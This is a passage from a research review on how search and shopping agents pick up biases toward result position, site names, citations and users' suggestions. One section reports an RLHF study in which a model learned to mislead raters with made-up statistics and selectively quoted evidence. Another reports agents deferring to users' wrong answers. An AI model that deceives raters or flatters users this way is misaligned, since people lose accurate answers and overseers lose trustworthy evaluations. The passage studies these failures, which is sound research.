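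None of the four judges could open the cited sources, so Hou and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to. They altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers without changing the answers. Shuffling the words in each title or giving false publication years made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A reader checking a source would probably find a wrong link more troublesome than a wrong year.

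The judges also penalized incorrect past years more than future years, even though future years are obviously impossible. They may have treated a recent-looking date as a good sign, though on SciArena they showed no significant preference for newer papers. Unlike ResearchQA's human annotators, they didn't significantly penalize answers whose citations and reference lists didn't match.

Larger commercial models also had trouble predicting researchers' votes. Zhao and colleagues tested several on 2,000 SciArena comparisons, and the best, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time. Newer models may do better. But two models can match human votes equally often and disagree with people for opposite reasons, so a model with a high agreement rate could still judge citations differently from researchers.

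### What each group would teach a reward model

A reward model trained on Search Arena's votes would probably learn to give higher scores to answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones. One trained on SciArena's votes would learn to mark irrelevant citations down. Further training could make the difference large. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain enough irrelevant citations to put them one unit ahead on that feature, and that the reward model's bonus or penalty equals the coefficient from the votes. Using the earlier formula for how training responds to rewards, the share of such answers would change as follows:

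| Votes behind the reward model | Bonus or penalty | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | +0.273 | 13% | 63% |
| SciArena | −0.154 | 9% | 2% |

This calculation assumes that the correlations are causal and that one unit means the same on both sites. The SciArena figure also combines irrelevant and contradicting citations. A real reward model might exaggerate or fail to learn either preference. The one trained on WebGPT's comparisons exaggerated the preference for length.

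Search Arena's data has already been used to train models. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues give the example of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a conference poster also titled *Search Arena*. Training on the votes could pass on the voters' taste for citations, though training on the users' questions alone would not. The number of votes is also growing quickly. By late January 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 183,043 votes on 19 search models, more than 14 times as many as Miroyan and colleagues analyzed.

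Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage from each source. They also recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents. OpenAI had given WebGPT's raters similar help, but usually let them skip to the final verdict.

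## Experiments that train a habit into a model or out of it

Votes show what raters reward, but to find out what a model learns from them, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the model's behavior changes too. That change in behavior is the fourth condition for an inherited habit. Few studies of web research have tested for it, and most of those cover a single choice, such as which of two results to pick or which sentence needs a citation.

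### Invented shops and Amazon

In the cleanest of these experiments, Song and colleagues made models favor an invented shop by putting its name on the better product more often. They started with real products that a search had returned for shopping requests. A language model had already judged which of the shopper's requirements each product met, without seeing where the product came from. In each of the 5,000 training pairs, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and that product was always the right answer. The researchers then replaced the real shop names and web addresses with invented names, such as Kelto and Varnis.

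Every pair appeared in both orders, so the model could not learn to favor a position. The training answers contained only the choice, without reasons, much like a log of clicks.

The test used 1,000 new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both shop names and in both positions, so a model that ignored the names would have chosen each shop half the time. In the most extreme case, the model chose the favored shop 75% of the time, so swapping the names must have changed which product it chose in at least half of the pairs.

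Song and colleagues then repeated the training with Amazon and three real competitors. All three models slightly favored Amazon before this training. The table shows the range across models in how often they chose the first shop in a tie.

| Shops compared | Before training | First shop better in 20% of training pairs | In 50% | In 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shops | about 50% | 24.5–28.5% | about 50% | 70.1–75.1% |
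| Amazon and eBay | 53.7–58.0% | 19.3–24.8% | 50.0–51.1% | 78.3–82.2% |
| Amazon and Etsy | 56.8–62.7% | 17.7–23.8% | 51.0–51.9% | 79.0–82.5% |
| Amazon and AliExpress | 54.6–60.0% | 18.4–25.3% | 49.7–51.1% | 78.0–82.4% |

Training on balanced data almost removed the preference for Amazon, and training on data that favored its competitors reversed it. The test used the same two-product format as the training, so it doesn't show whether the preference would return when an agent chooses from a full page of live results.

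After unbalanced training, the models generally ended further from an even split when the shops had real names than when the names were invented. Amazon's head start could explain this where the training favored Amazon, but not where it favored the other shops. Models may learn more readily about names that appeared in their earlier training, but the experiment did not test this.

The models came to prefer a shop's name because it often appeared beside the better product, although nothing in the training labels reflected a liking for any shop. The driving model in de Haan and colleagues' example similarly learned to brake when a dashboard light came on. Hiding site names from raters would therefore not prevent a source preference if the names were still in the model's input.

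Existing models may have picked up source preferences this way. Song and colleagues found that, among the sites that came up most often, models tended to prefer those whose items met more of the requirements. They caution that this doesn't show what the models' training data contained.

Balancing the data is not always the right fix. A publisher's name can be evidence, since some publishers check their facts and others don't. If every site were right equally often in the training data, a model would learn to ignore that evidence, even for claims it had no other way to check.

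### Which sentences need a citation

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Wikipedia's editors had tagged each sentence for a problem, such as vague wording or a doubtful claim. After the researchers removed broken items, 2,596 pairs remained.

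People most wanted citations for medical claims, choosing them over vaguely worded sentences 75.9% of the time. Ando and Harada gave the same pairs of sentences to 11 models. DeepSeek matched people's choices most often, in 62.7% of pairs, while the smallest model, Llama 1B, did no better than chance.

All the models except Llama 1B were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed". People chose these sentences 58.7% of the time, and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time. Ando and Harada think the models learned this from their training text, where the tag is probably common. If they are right, the models disagreed with the people in the study partly because the models had learned the habits of Wikipedia's editors.

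This part of the study did not change any training data, so other explanations remain possible. Editors usually have a reason for asking for a source, and a model could detect the same features of a sentence without having learned anything from the tag. Some of the tagged sentences were medical claims, for which models may have a stronger preference for citations than people do. Two large models, Mistral Large and Command R+, exceeded the human rate by less than 5%, though they were probably trained on plenty of Wikipedia too.

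Ando and Harada then trained five open models by DPO on about half of the human choices and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Agreement with people before training | Relative change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | +11.8% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | +9.1% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | −1.6% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | −0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | +9.7% |

Llama 1B gained the most, rising from chance level to about 56% agreement, still well below where Llama 70B had started. With 1,288 test pairs, chance could shift a score by two or three percentage points, so the two small declines mean little. Ando and Harada conclude that DPO can reduce the influence of Wikipedia. But they report only how often the trained models agreed with people, not whether those models still favored the tagged sentences.

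Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have made the same choice, and this makes all the scores hard to interpret. If two people would have agreed on only 55% of pairs, a model that always picked the majority's choice could match a single person at most about 66% of the time. The best models would already be close to that limit, and further training could raise their scores only a little.

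### Copying people's searches

Some researchers train models to imitate people searching or shopping so that the models can stand in for real users. These researchers want to keep the habits that the developer of a research agent might want to remove, so their work helps show how much of a person's behavior a model can pick up by copying.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-Like Thinking in Search Simulations with Large Language Models*, recorded 31 people in China thinking aloud as they worked through up to ten search tasks each. The 296 sessions contained 732 queries and 1,425 clicks. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on the recordings and tested it on two other collections of human searches, one from a laboratory and one from people's own devices.

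The table compares the fine-tuned model with older methods and with GPT-3.5, which was instructed to act as a searcher but did not have that training. The query score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a real query. The click score, F1, is high only if a model predicts most of the real clicks and few false ones. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Behavior and setting | Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Older method |
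|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, laboratory | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.15 (frequent words) |
| Queries, own devices | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.11 (frequent words) |
| Clicks, laboratory | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 (position-based model) |
| Clicks, own devices | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.35 (position-based model) |
| Stopping, laboratory | 70% correct | 61% | 66% (fixed depth) |
| Stopping, own devices | 60% correct | 57% | 50% (fixed depth) |

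The fine-tuned model's queries were the closest to people's, but its advantage was small outside the laboratory. It predicted when people would stop only somewhat better than a fixed rule did. Zhang and colleagues judge the traditional models better for clicks, although the scores are mixed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 are different models.

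Recording people's reasons did not help much. When one version of the model learned to produce a searcher's thoughts before each action, its query score in the laboratory test fell to 0.39, and it predicted stopping correctly only 60% of the time. These results give some reason to doubt that thinking aloud could teach a model when to skip the top result. But the participants left about a quarter of their clicks unexplained, and the test measured how closely the model resembled ordinary searchers, not how good its research was.

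*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better before-and-after comparison. It used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 people, with about 231,000 actions in total. Before training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B predicted a shopper's exact next action 4.25% of the time. After training on other sessions, its accuracy rose to 16.67%, compared with 11.86% for DeepSeek-R1, the best model without this training. Adding reasons that another language model had made up for each action raised accuracy only slightly, to 17.26%.

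The recordings clearly made the model behave more like the shoppers, but it still missed more than four in five of their actions. The score is strict, since a shopper often has several sensible things to click. It also doesn't show which habits the model learned. A model could score higher by learning that people usually open a product after searching, without picking up any preference for the first product or a familiar brand.

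Copying single steps can also fail to reproduce a habit that shows only over a whole session. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, argue that step-by-step imitation often produces shoppers who explore far too much or hardly at all. It also teaches the model to copy noise, such as scrolling too far by accident and then scrolling back. Their remedy adds reinforcement learning that compares each simulated session with a real one. For each type of action, such as clicking a product or adding it to the cart, the penalty is roughly

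|number in the simulated session − number in the real session| / number in the real session

If the real shopper clicked four products and the simulated shopper clicked eight, the penalty for clicks is about 1. A developer could use a similar reward to train an agent to search as briefly as people do. Without such a reward, an agent that learned each step from people might still stop much earlier or later than they did.

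### Missing the position effect

None of these scores shows whether a model learned to click results because they rank at the top or only because they are relevant. To find out, researchers would have to swap the top results, as Joachims and colleagues did with students, and compare how much the swap changes the model's clicks with how much it changes people's.

Models without such training may miss position bias. In *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2024) had GPT-3.5 play users of academic libraries, with profiles based on real searchers. It predicted clicks correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for an older simulator trained partly on the library's own records. The researchers suggest that their simulator may have trailed because it didn't capture position bias well, but they didn't test this explanation, and the gap is small.

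Models can also show a position effect where people have almost none. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human raters with models simulating them. Each rater ranked four answers in random order, so without a position effect, each position would be ranked best 25% of the time. People ranked the first answer best 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. The simulated raters ranked the first best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. A developer who trained a reward model on these simulated ratings could introduce a preference for the first answer that the human raters didn't have.

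Better instructions don't seem to make a model search like a person if it hasn't been trained to. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling it to be brief or showing it real messages changed the length, but its sessions were still easy to tell from human ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that GPT's first clicks on web pages differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks. GPT often settled on one option whose words matched the task, while people spread their clicks more widely. These differences make it less likely that reading so much human writing is enough to make a model search as people do.

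### Raters who can't check the source

Training on ratings can change how a model presents evidence as well as which sources it prefers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an influential but disputed example. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model. In the experiment, a model based on Llama 2 answered questions on stories of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them.

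Training made the arguments more convincing without making the answers more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers beforehand and 65.1% afterwards. The reward model was trained on ratings of similar arguments. With a reward model trained on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

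The model had made up evidence before training, but people found the evidence it made up afterward more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real passages from the story that seemed to support a wrong answer. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained other models on whether their answers were correct, and those models misled people far less often.

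In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran part of its experiment. They found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could not tell a true argument from a false one. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't penalized for a wrong one, it could raise its score only by sounding persuasive.

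The critics then gave both models the full story and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. With the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or its reasoning must also have made a difference.

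Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so they haven't shown that people would find the corrected model's wrong answers any less convincing. They also reran only one of the three experiments. In a programming experiment, acceptance of wrong programs had risen from 29.6% to 47.9%. Chandna and colleagues found shortened inputs there too, but would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect.

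*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend their design. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics are right that this is a poor model of RLHF in general, since a developer would normally supply the text that a question is about. It is a better model of how people rate cited answers. Search Arena's voters would often have had to open a page to notice that a citation was irrelevant, and GopherCite's reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document.

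For search agents, the corrected experiment suggests letting the reward model read the cited pages. It doesn't prove that this would be enough, because the critics gave the full story back to both the reward model and the model in training at the same time. Either change alone might have helped less.

### Demonstrators of different skill

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on web searches by people of different research skill and then compared the resulting agents. The fact-checkers and students in Wineburg and McGrew's study searched so differently that a model should learn different habits from each group, but this is still a prediction. The same comparison is missing for raters, since Wen and colleagues note that they did not study people of varying ability.

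*Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes the closest experiment, which took place in a simulated world. The researchers trained models on routes taken by artificial novices and experts, including some routes that the expert corrected partway. In some versions, a marker indicated whose actions came next, and the researchers supplied the expert's marker at test time. They found that distinguishing novices from experts this way helped the model learn.

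The same idea could help with recordings that mix novice and expert web searches. In the earlier example, a novice opened the first result and an expert the third, and the model could do no better than split its choices between them. If each recording were labeled with the searcher's skill, the model could predict both choices correctly, and the developer could then ask for the expert's behavior. Someone would have to judge the searchers' skill beforehand, and the labels would not teach the model why the expert chose the third result.

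One reason for the gap is that developers now rely less on human demonstrators. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) notes known problems with the quality and consistency of human annotation, and replaces each human role in making training data with a language model.

*PrimeSeeker* (2026) varies the help given to its teacher models. Highlighting useful evidence made the teachers' searches more accurate. Highlighting random passages made the searches much less accurate and led the teachers to use their tools more. But the paper's "expert" searches come from models rather than people, and this comparison measured the teachers, not an agent trained on their searches.

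The missing experiment could be small. Fact-checkers and students could answer the same questions in the same tabbed browser, with the same search results. WebGPT's demonstrations took about 15 minutes each, so 300 from each group would take about 150 hours in total, a tenth of what OpenAI recorded. Zhang and colleagues worked with about 300 sessions, though teaching a model to investigate a source might take more. Researchers would then train one copy of a model on each group's demonstrations, give both copies unfamiliar sites with hidden sponsors, and count how often each left the site to look up who ran it. If only the copy trained on fact-checkers did so, the difference would have come from the demonstrations. If neither did, there might have been too few recordings, or the model might have needed the fact-checkers' reasons as well as their clicks.

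## Tests of how result order and early evidence sway search agents

Testing a finished model can show that it has a habit and how much the habit hurts its performance, but not where the habit came from. Researchers can isolate the effect of position by reordering an agent's search results, as Joachims and colleagues did with students.

### Swapping two documents

The Stellenbrook Symposium belongs to one of 1,000 small invented worlds that Xiao and Yu generated from templates. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, which are typically 17 or 18 words long. Agents can run a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with nine-word snippets, or open a document to read it in full.

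To test the effect of order, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results. It always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They ran ten models in 200 worlds each, once with the wrong document above the right one and once the other way round, and allowed three actions per run. For each model, they calculated

Position effect = % of runs ending in the wrong answer with the wrong document first − % with the right document first

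A model that ignored order would score about zero. Nine models scored clearly higher, from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The table omits Fable 5, which scored 9.6, because it returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The last two columns cover only the runs with the wrong document first.

| Model | Position effect (points) | Declined to choose, both orders | Opened a document supporting the right answer | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
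|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 88% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 95% | 16% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 83% | 34% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 29% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 99% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 80% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 96% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 91% | 66% |

GLM-5 had the smallest position effect partly because it declined to choose in 89% of runs. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that a model found the right answer. Declining is defensible when there is one document on each side, but it isn't very useful.

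Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, so the models didn't have to search. In this setup, putting a wrong document first had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than five points for those nine. The tenth, Qwen3-Next, still showed an effect of 7.5 points.

The two tests differ in several ways, so they don't establish that searching itself creates the position effect. Models in the second test read full documents instead of snippets and had no actions to ration. They also saw three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, whereas the first page of results in the first test showed one of each. A model that only counted documents would have been swayed by order in the first test and unaffected in the second.

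### Errors before and after opening a page

A search result's position can affect which pages an agent opens or what it believes after reading them. Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 runs and in 61 of the other 142. MiniMax opened a document supporting the right answer in 181 runs but still gave the wrong answer in about two-thirds of those runs.

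Making an agent open more pages might therefore help Opus 5 and do little for MiniMax. But Opus 5 may have opened the second document mainly when it was already less likely to accept the first. If so, these figures overstate how much it would help to make Opus 5 open more pages.

Models also differ in how readily they open a distracting result. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested agents on collections that included true documents about a slightly different question. Snippets from these documents appeared in all 100 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch and all 100 of Gemini 3 Flash, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in only 2. Across all the models and tests, adding such documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points.

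Over a longer search, order can change the balance of the evidence an agent reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 200 questions from medical reviews and scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. They listed the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. When two small open models searched over four rounds, changing the order shifted the average score of the studies they read by about 0.24.

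### Dead ends

An agent's earlier work can also keep it on the wrong track. One of Xiao and Yu's questions is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads through the event's organizing committee to a company unconnected to the answer.

Xiao and Yu gave models a made-up record of ten searches along the false trail, then let them continue for up to twelve actions. For comparison, other runs began with no record or with a record of about the same length containing ten irrelevant searches. They counted a model as having changed direction if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents on the productive route.

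Without a record, all nine models tested changed direction every time. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 87% of runs after irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the dead end. The length of the record therefore explains 13 points of its 76.5-point drop, and the content of the dead end explains the rest. Seven other models changed direction 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after irrelevant searches, while MiniMax always changed direction.

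This looks like the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already invested in it. Xiao and Yu note that psychologists have linked the effect to personal responsibility for the failing course of action. But describing the earlier searches as the model's own work rather than someone else's made no detectable difference to any model. The prompt also told models to continue where they had left off, which some may have taken as a reason to continue the same line of search.

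### Wrong hypotheses

In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. This lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models by 15.2 to 43.5 points. It had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The logs show where each model went wrong. OpenAI's test of WebGPT with leading questions could not show this. When the user suggested a name, GPT-5.6 Luna included it in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries mostly returned documents that supported the suggestion. Documents supporting the right answer appeared in 20.5% of Luna's runs, down from 76% without a suggestion.

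Such documents usually appeared in Qwen3-Next's results, but it opened them in only 25.5% of runs, compared with 58% without the suggestion. MiniMax opened them in about two-thirds of runs and then gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of those runs.

These models may have been deferring to the user, whereas people with confirmation bias favor what they already believe. When a model stated its own hypothesis before searching, its accuracy changed much less, by between −6 and +9.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because a model's own hypothesis was sometimes right and often differed from the user's.

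Xiao and Yu then told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. The table shows how this changed the models' behavior when the user had suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Change in runs that opened counter-evidence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
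| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

MiniMax opened more opposing pages and became less accurate. GLM-5 opened hardly any more but became much more accurate, presumably because it made better use of what it read. The number of opposing pages an agent opens is therefore a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory and didn't test the instruction on the other models.

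### One false article at the top

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents on longer documents and let them search far more. They generated four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites and wrote 587 questions about them, excluding any that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. Six OpenAI models then attempted each question ten times with normal results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results page, for 70,440 runs in total. The true articles remained available, and agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds.

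The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls, barely more than the 6.45 it made under normal conditions. The models' stated confidence stayed high when they were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and repeated its claim with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false answer.

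People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one world, they answered 98% correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur present this only to show that the questions were answerable. Participants knew the world was invented and were told to treat every source as potentially unreliable. The agents were also prompted to be skeptical, but they weren't told that the world was fictional. Each question also came up twice, once in each condition, so participants could have remembered something from the first time.

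All six models are now old; the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar 100-question test on newer models. The table shows the models that did reasonably well without a false document. The two tests used different questions, so each row is best read on its own.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
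| *Synthetic Web* | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| *Synthetic Web* | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |

Better models haven't solved the problem, but neither test shows how much of it is due to position. Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first, so their results don't show what effect it would have had in fifth place. In *DRNOISE*, the false document had no fixed position, but it was the only document that stated an answer outright. Agents had to piece together the true answer from several records, so they may have accepted the false one because it saved them work, wherever it appeared. The same could be true of some errors in *Synthetic Web*.

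The false document in *DRNOISE* also led to shorter searches, and some agents kept the false answer after their searches had returned decisive evidence against it. Prompts to verify claims helped only partly. The software around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in the main test and 48 in a different research framework.

### Order and citations

Order seems to matter less when an agent chooses which of several agreeing sources to cite. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent answer 129 everyday questions using live web searches. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a results list, but only 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Search engines tend to put better pages first, so page quality could explain much of this 42.3-point gap.

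To separate the two explanations, Selvam and Ghosh picked 113 pairs of pages, each from a single search, in which both pages supported the same fact. They saved the agent's complete search history, swapped the two pages within it and had the model write the answer again. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited when it came above the other, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In a second set of 56 pairs, the difference was exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

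Most of the 42-point gap therefore probably reflects the quality of the pages or how well they fit the query. Answers also vary from run to run, which makes small effects hard to detect. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model regenerate answers with nothing changed, about 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page flipped.

These findings are compatible with Xiao and Yu's. GPT-5.4 received up to 10,000 characters of text from every result, so it never had to choose which pages to open. The sources also agreed, so the choice of citation didn't determine the answer. And because the search history was frozen, the experiment couldn't detect any effect of order on what the agent would have searched for next. When Xiao and Yu gave models the full text of all the evidence, order again had little effect.

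### Position in an online store

Position effects can persist even when all the information is in view. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four, with everything needed to choose between them on a single page. They shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models to buy one.

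All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Allouah and colleagues estimate that if Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose that product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price.

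Position may affect shopping choices more because there is often no right answer. If two staplers are about equally good, even a slight preference for one position can decide which one the agent buys. The same preference may not change the agent's answer to a question when the documents make the correct answer clear.

Position also swayed the models when they saw a plain text list instead of a web page. Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, and Gemini favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias.

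### Explanations other than human habit

A tight budget explains some of these errors. An earlier version of Xiao and Yu's test let agents exceed the three-action limit by making several calls at once. Opus 5's position effect was 7 points in that version and 36 in the next, which enforced the limit. The change made little difference for most of the other models. A tight budget can't explain the errors in *Synthetic Web*, where GPT-5 used fewer than seven of its 100 rounds on average. GPT-5 may still have learned during training to stop early, even though the test didn't require it to.

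Short snippets could produce a position effect even in an agent that has no bias toward the top. If an agent reads down a list and stops at the first apparent answer, as Keane and colleagues suspected people do, the order of the snippets will determine its answer. The snippets in Xiao and Yu's worlds often revealed part of a candidate's name, and Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong answer in all 24 runs where it never opened a document supporting the right one. Snippets matter less for MiniMax, which usually went wrong after reading a full document that supported a wrong answer.

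The way models process long inputs is another possible cause. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents overweight the top result much as models overweight the beginning and end of a long text, but they didn't measure this. Xiao and Yu's five supplied documents totaled fewer than 100 words, too few to reveal much about long inputs. Selvam and Ghosh's agent read far more text, a median of 12 different pages per question, and still showed little sign of favoring the higher page. That makes a strong bias of this kind in GPT-5.4 less likely, at least for citations.

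Trusting the ranking may also be reasonable. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a person who treats a page's rank as evidence of its relevance when deciding whether to keep looking. By Joachims and colleagues' figures, Google put the better of its top two results first 62.4% of the time. If the same rate held for accuracy, and an agent read two otherwise equally reliable documents that disagreed, the top one would have a 62.4% chance of being right. On this view, MiniMax guessed sensibly in a test whose ranking happened to be uninformative.

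However, this argument doesn't stretch far. Suppose each document is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently. One more document on the other side lowers the top result's chance of being right from 62.4% to about 42%:

Odds = (0.624 / 0.376) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.71

In *Synthetic Web*, several independent articles typically supported the truth, so an agent that trusted the ranking sensibly would have dropped the false claim after reading two or three of them. The shopping agents' behavior is also hard to explain as reasoned trust, since they kept favoring certain positions even when told to ignore position.

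A comparison of models with people gives little support to the idea that models copied a general human preference for the top of a list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose from 48 unfamiliar songs by title and then recommend some after reading the lyrics. When the list was in random order, position affected most of the models less than it had affected people in an earlier experiment. But when the models could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, their choices shifted about nine times as much as people's had. The comparison is rough because the people had listened to real music and downloaded it.

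Shah and Ozgur come closest to proposing an inherited habit. They suggest that models may have learned to read the top result and then answer, because this usually works with an ordinary search engine. Models could have learned this from human demonstrations, but reinforcement learning with a good search engine would also reward it.

None of these researchers changed a model's training, so they can't say which it was. The closest thing to such a change was Google's replacement of the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference then switched from the bottom row of the store to the top. People's habits can't have reversed between the two versions, so something in how Google built or trained the model must have caused the switch.

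## Tests of how source names and credibility cues sway models

A source preference is a tendency to favor items from one site over equally good items from another. It is harder to measure than a position effect because researchers can reorder search results without altering them, but results from different sites usually differ in content as well as in name. To separate the two, researchers can compare results that suit the request equally well or put different names on the same text.

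### Matching results from different sites

Song and colleagues used both. Besides training models to favor invented shops, they tested 12 existing models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers. They measured the models' preferences in five steps:

1. The agent writes a query and receives up to ten live results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. It can select as many as it likes or search again, but it can't open a page.
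2. As in the training experiment, another language model judges which requirements each result meets, without seeing where it came from. In a check, it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.
3. The researchers pair results from the same list that come from different sites and meet exactly the same requirements.
4. They show the agent the list in every rotation, so that each result appears once in each position.
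5. They compare how the agent treated the two paired results when each stood in the same position.

Suppose a list contains three shirts. The ones from Amazon and Walmart are both blue and washable, while the one from eBay is only washable. Amazon and Walmart form a pair, and the agent sees three versions of the list in separate runs:

| Run | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon | Walmart | eBay |
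| 2 | eBay | Amazon | Walmart |
| 3 | Walmart | eBay | Amazon |

Amazon's shirt is at the top in run 1, and Walmart's is at the top in run 3. If the agent selects Amazon's shirt in run 1 but not Walmart's in run 3, Amazon wins that comparison. If it selects both or neither, they tie. The researchers make the same comparison for the middle and bottom positions.

A site could win often just because its usual rivals are unpopular. Song and colleagues therefore fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and gives each site a rating, β, with the average site at 0. They convert the rating into a preference score:

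Score = [exp(β) − 1] / [exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2)]

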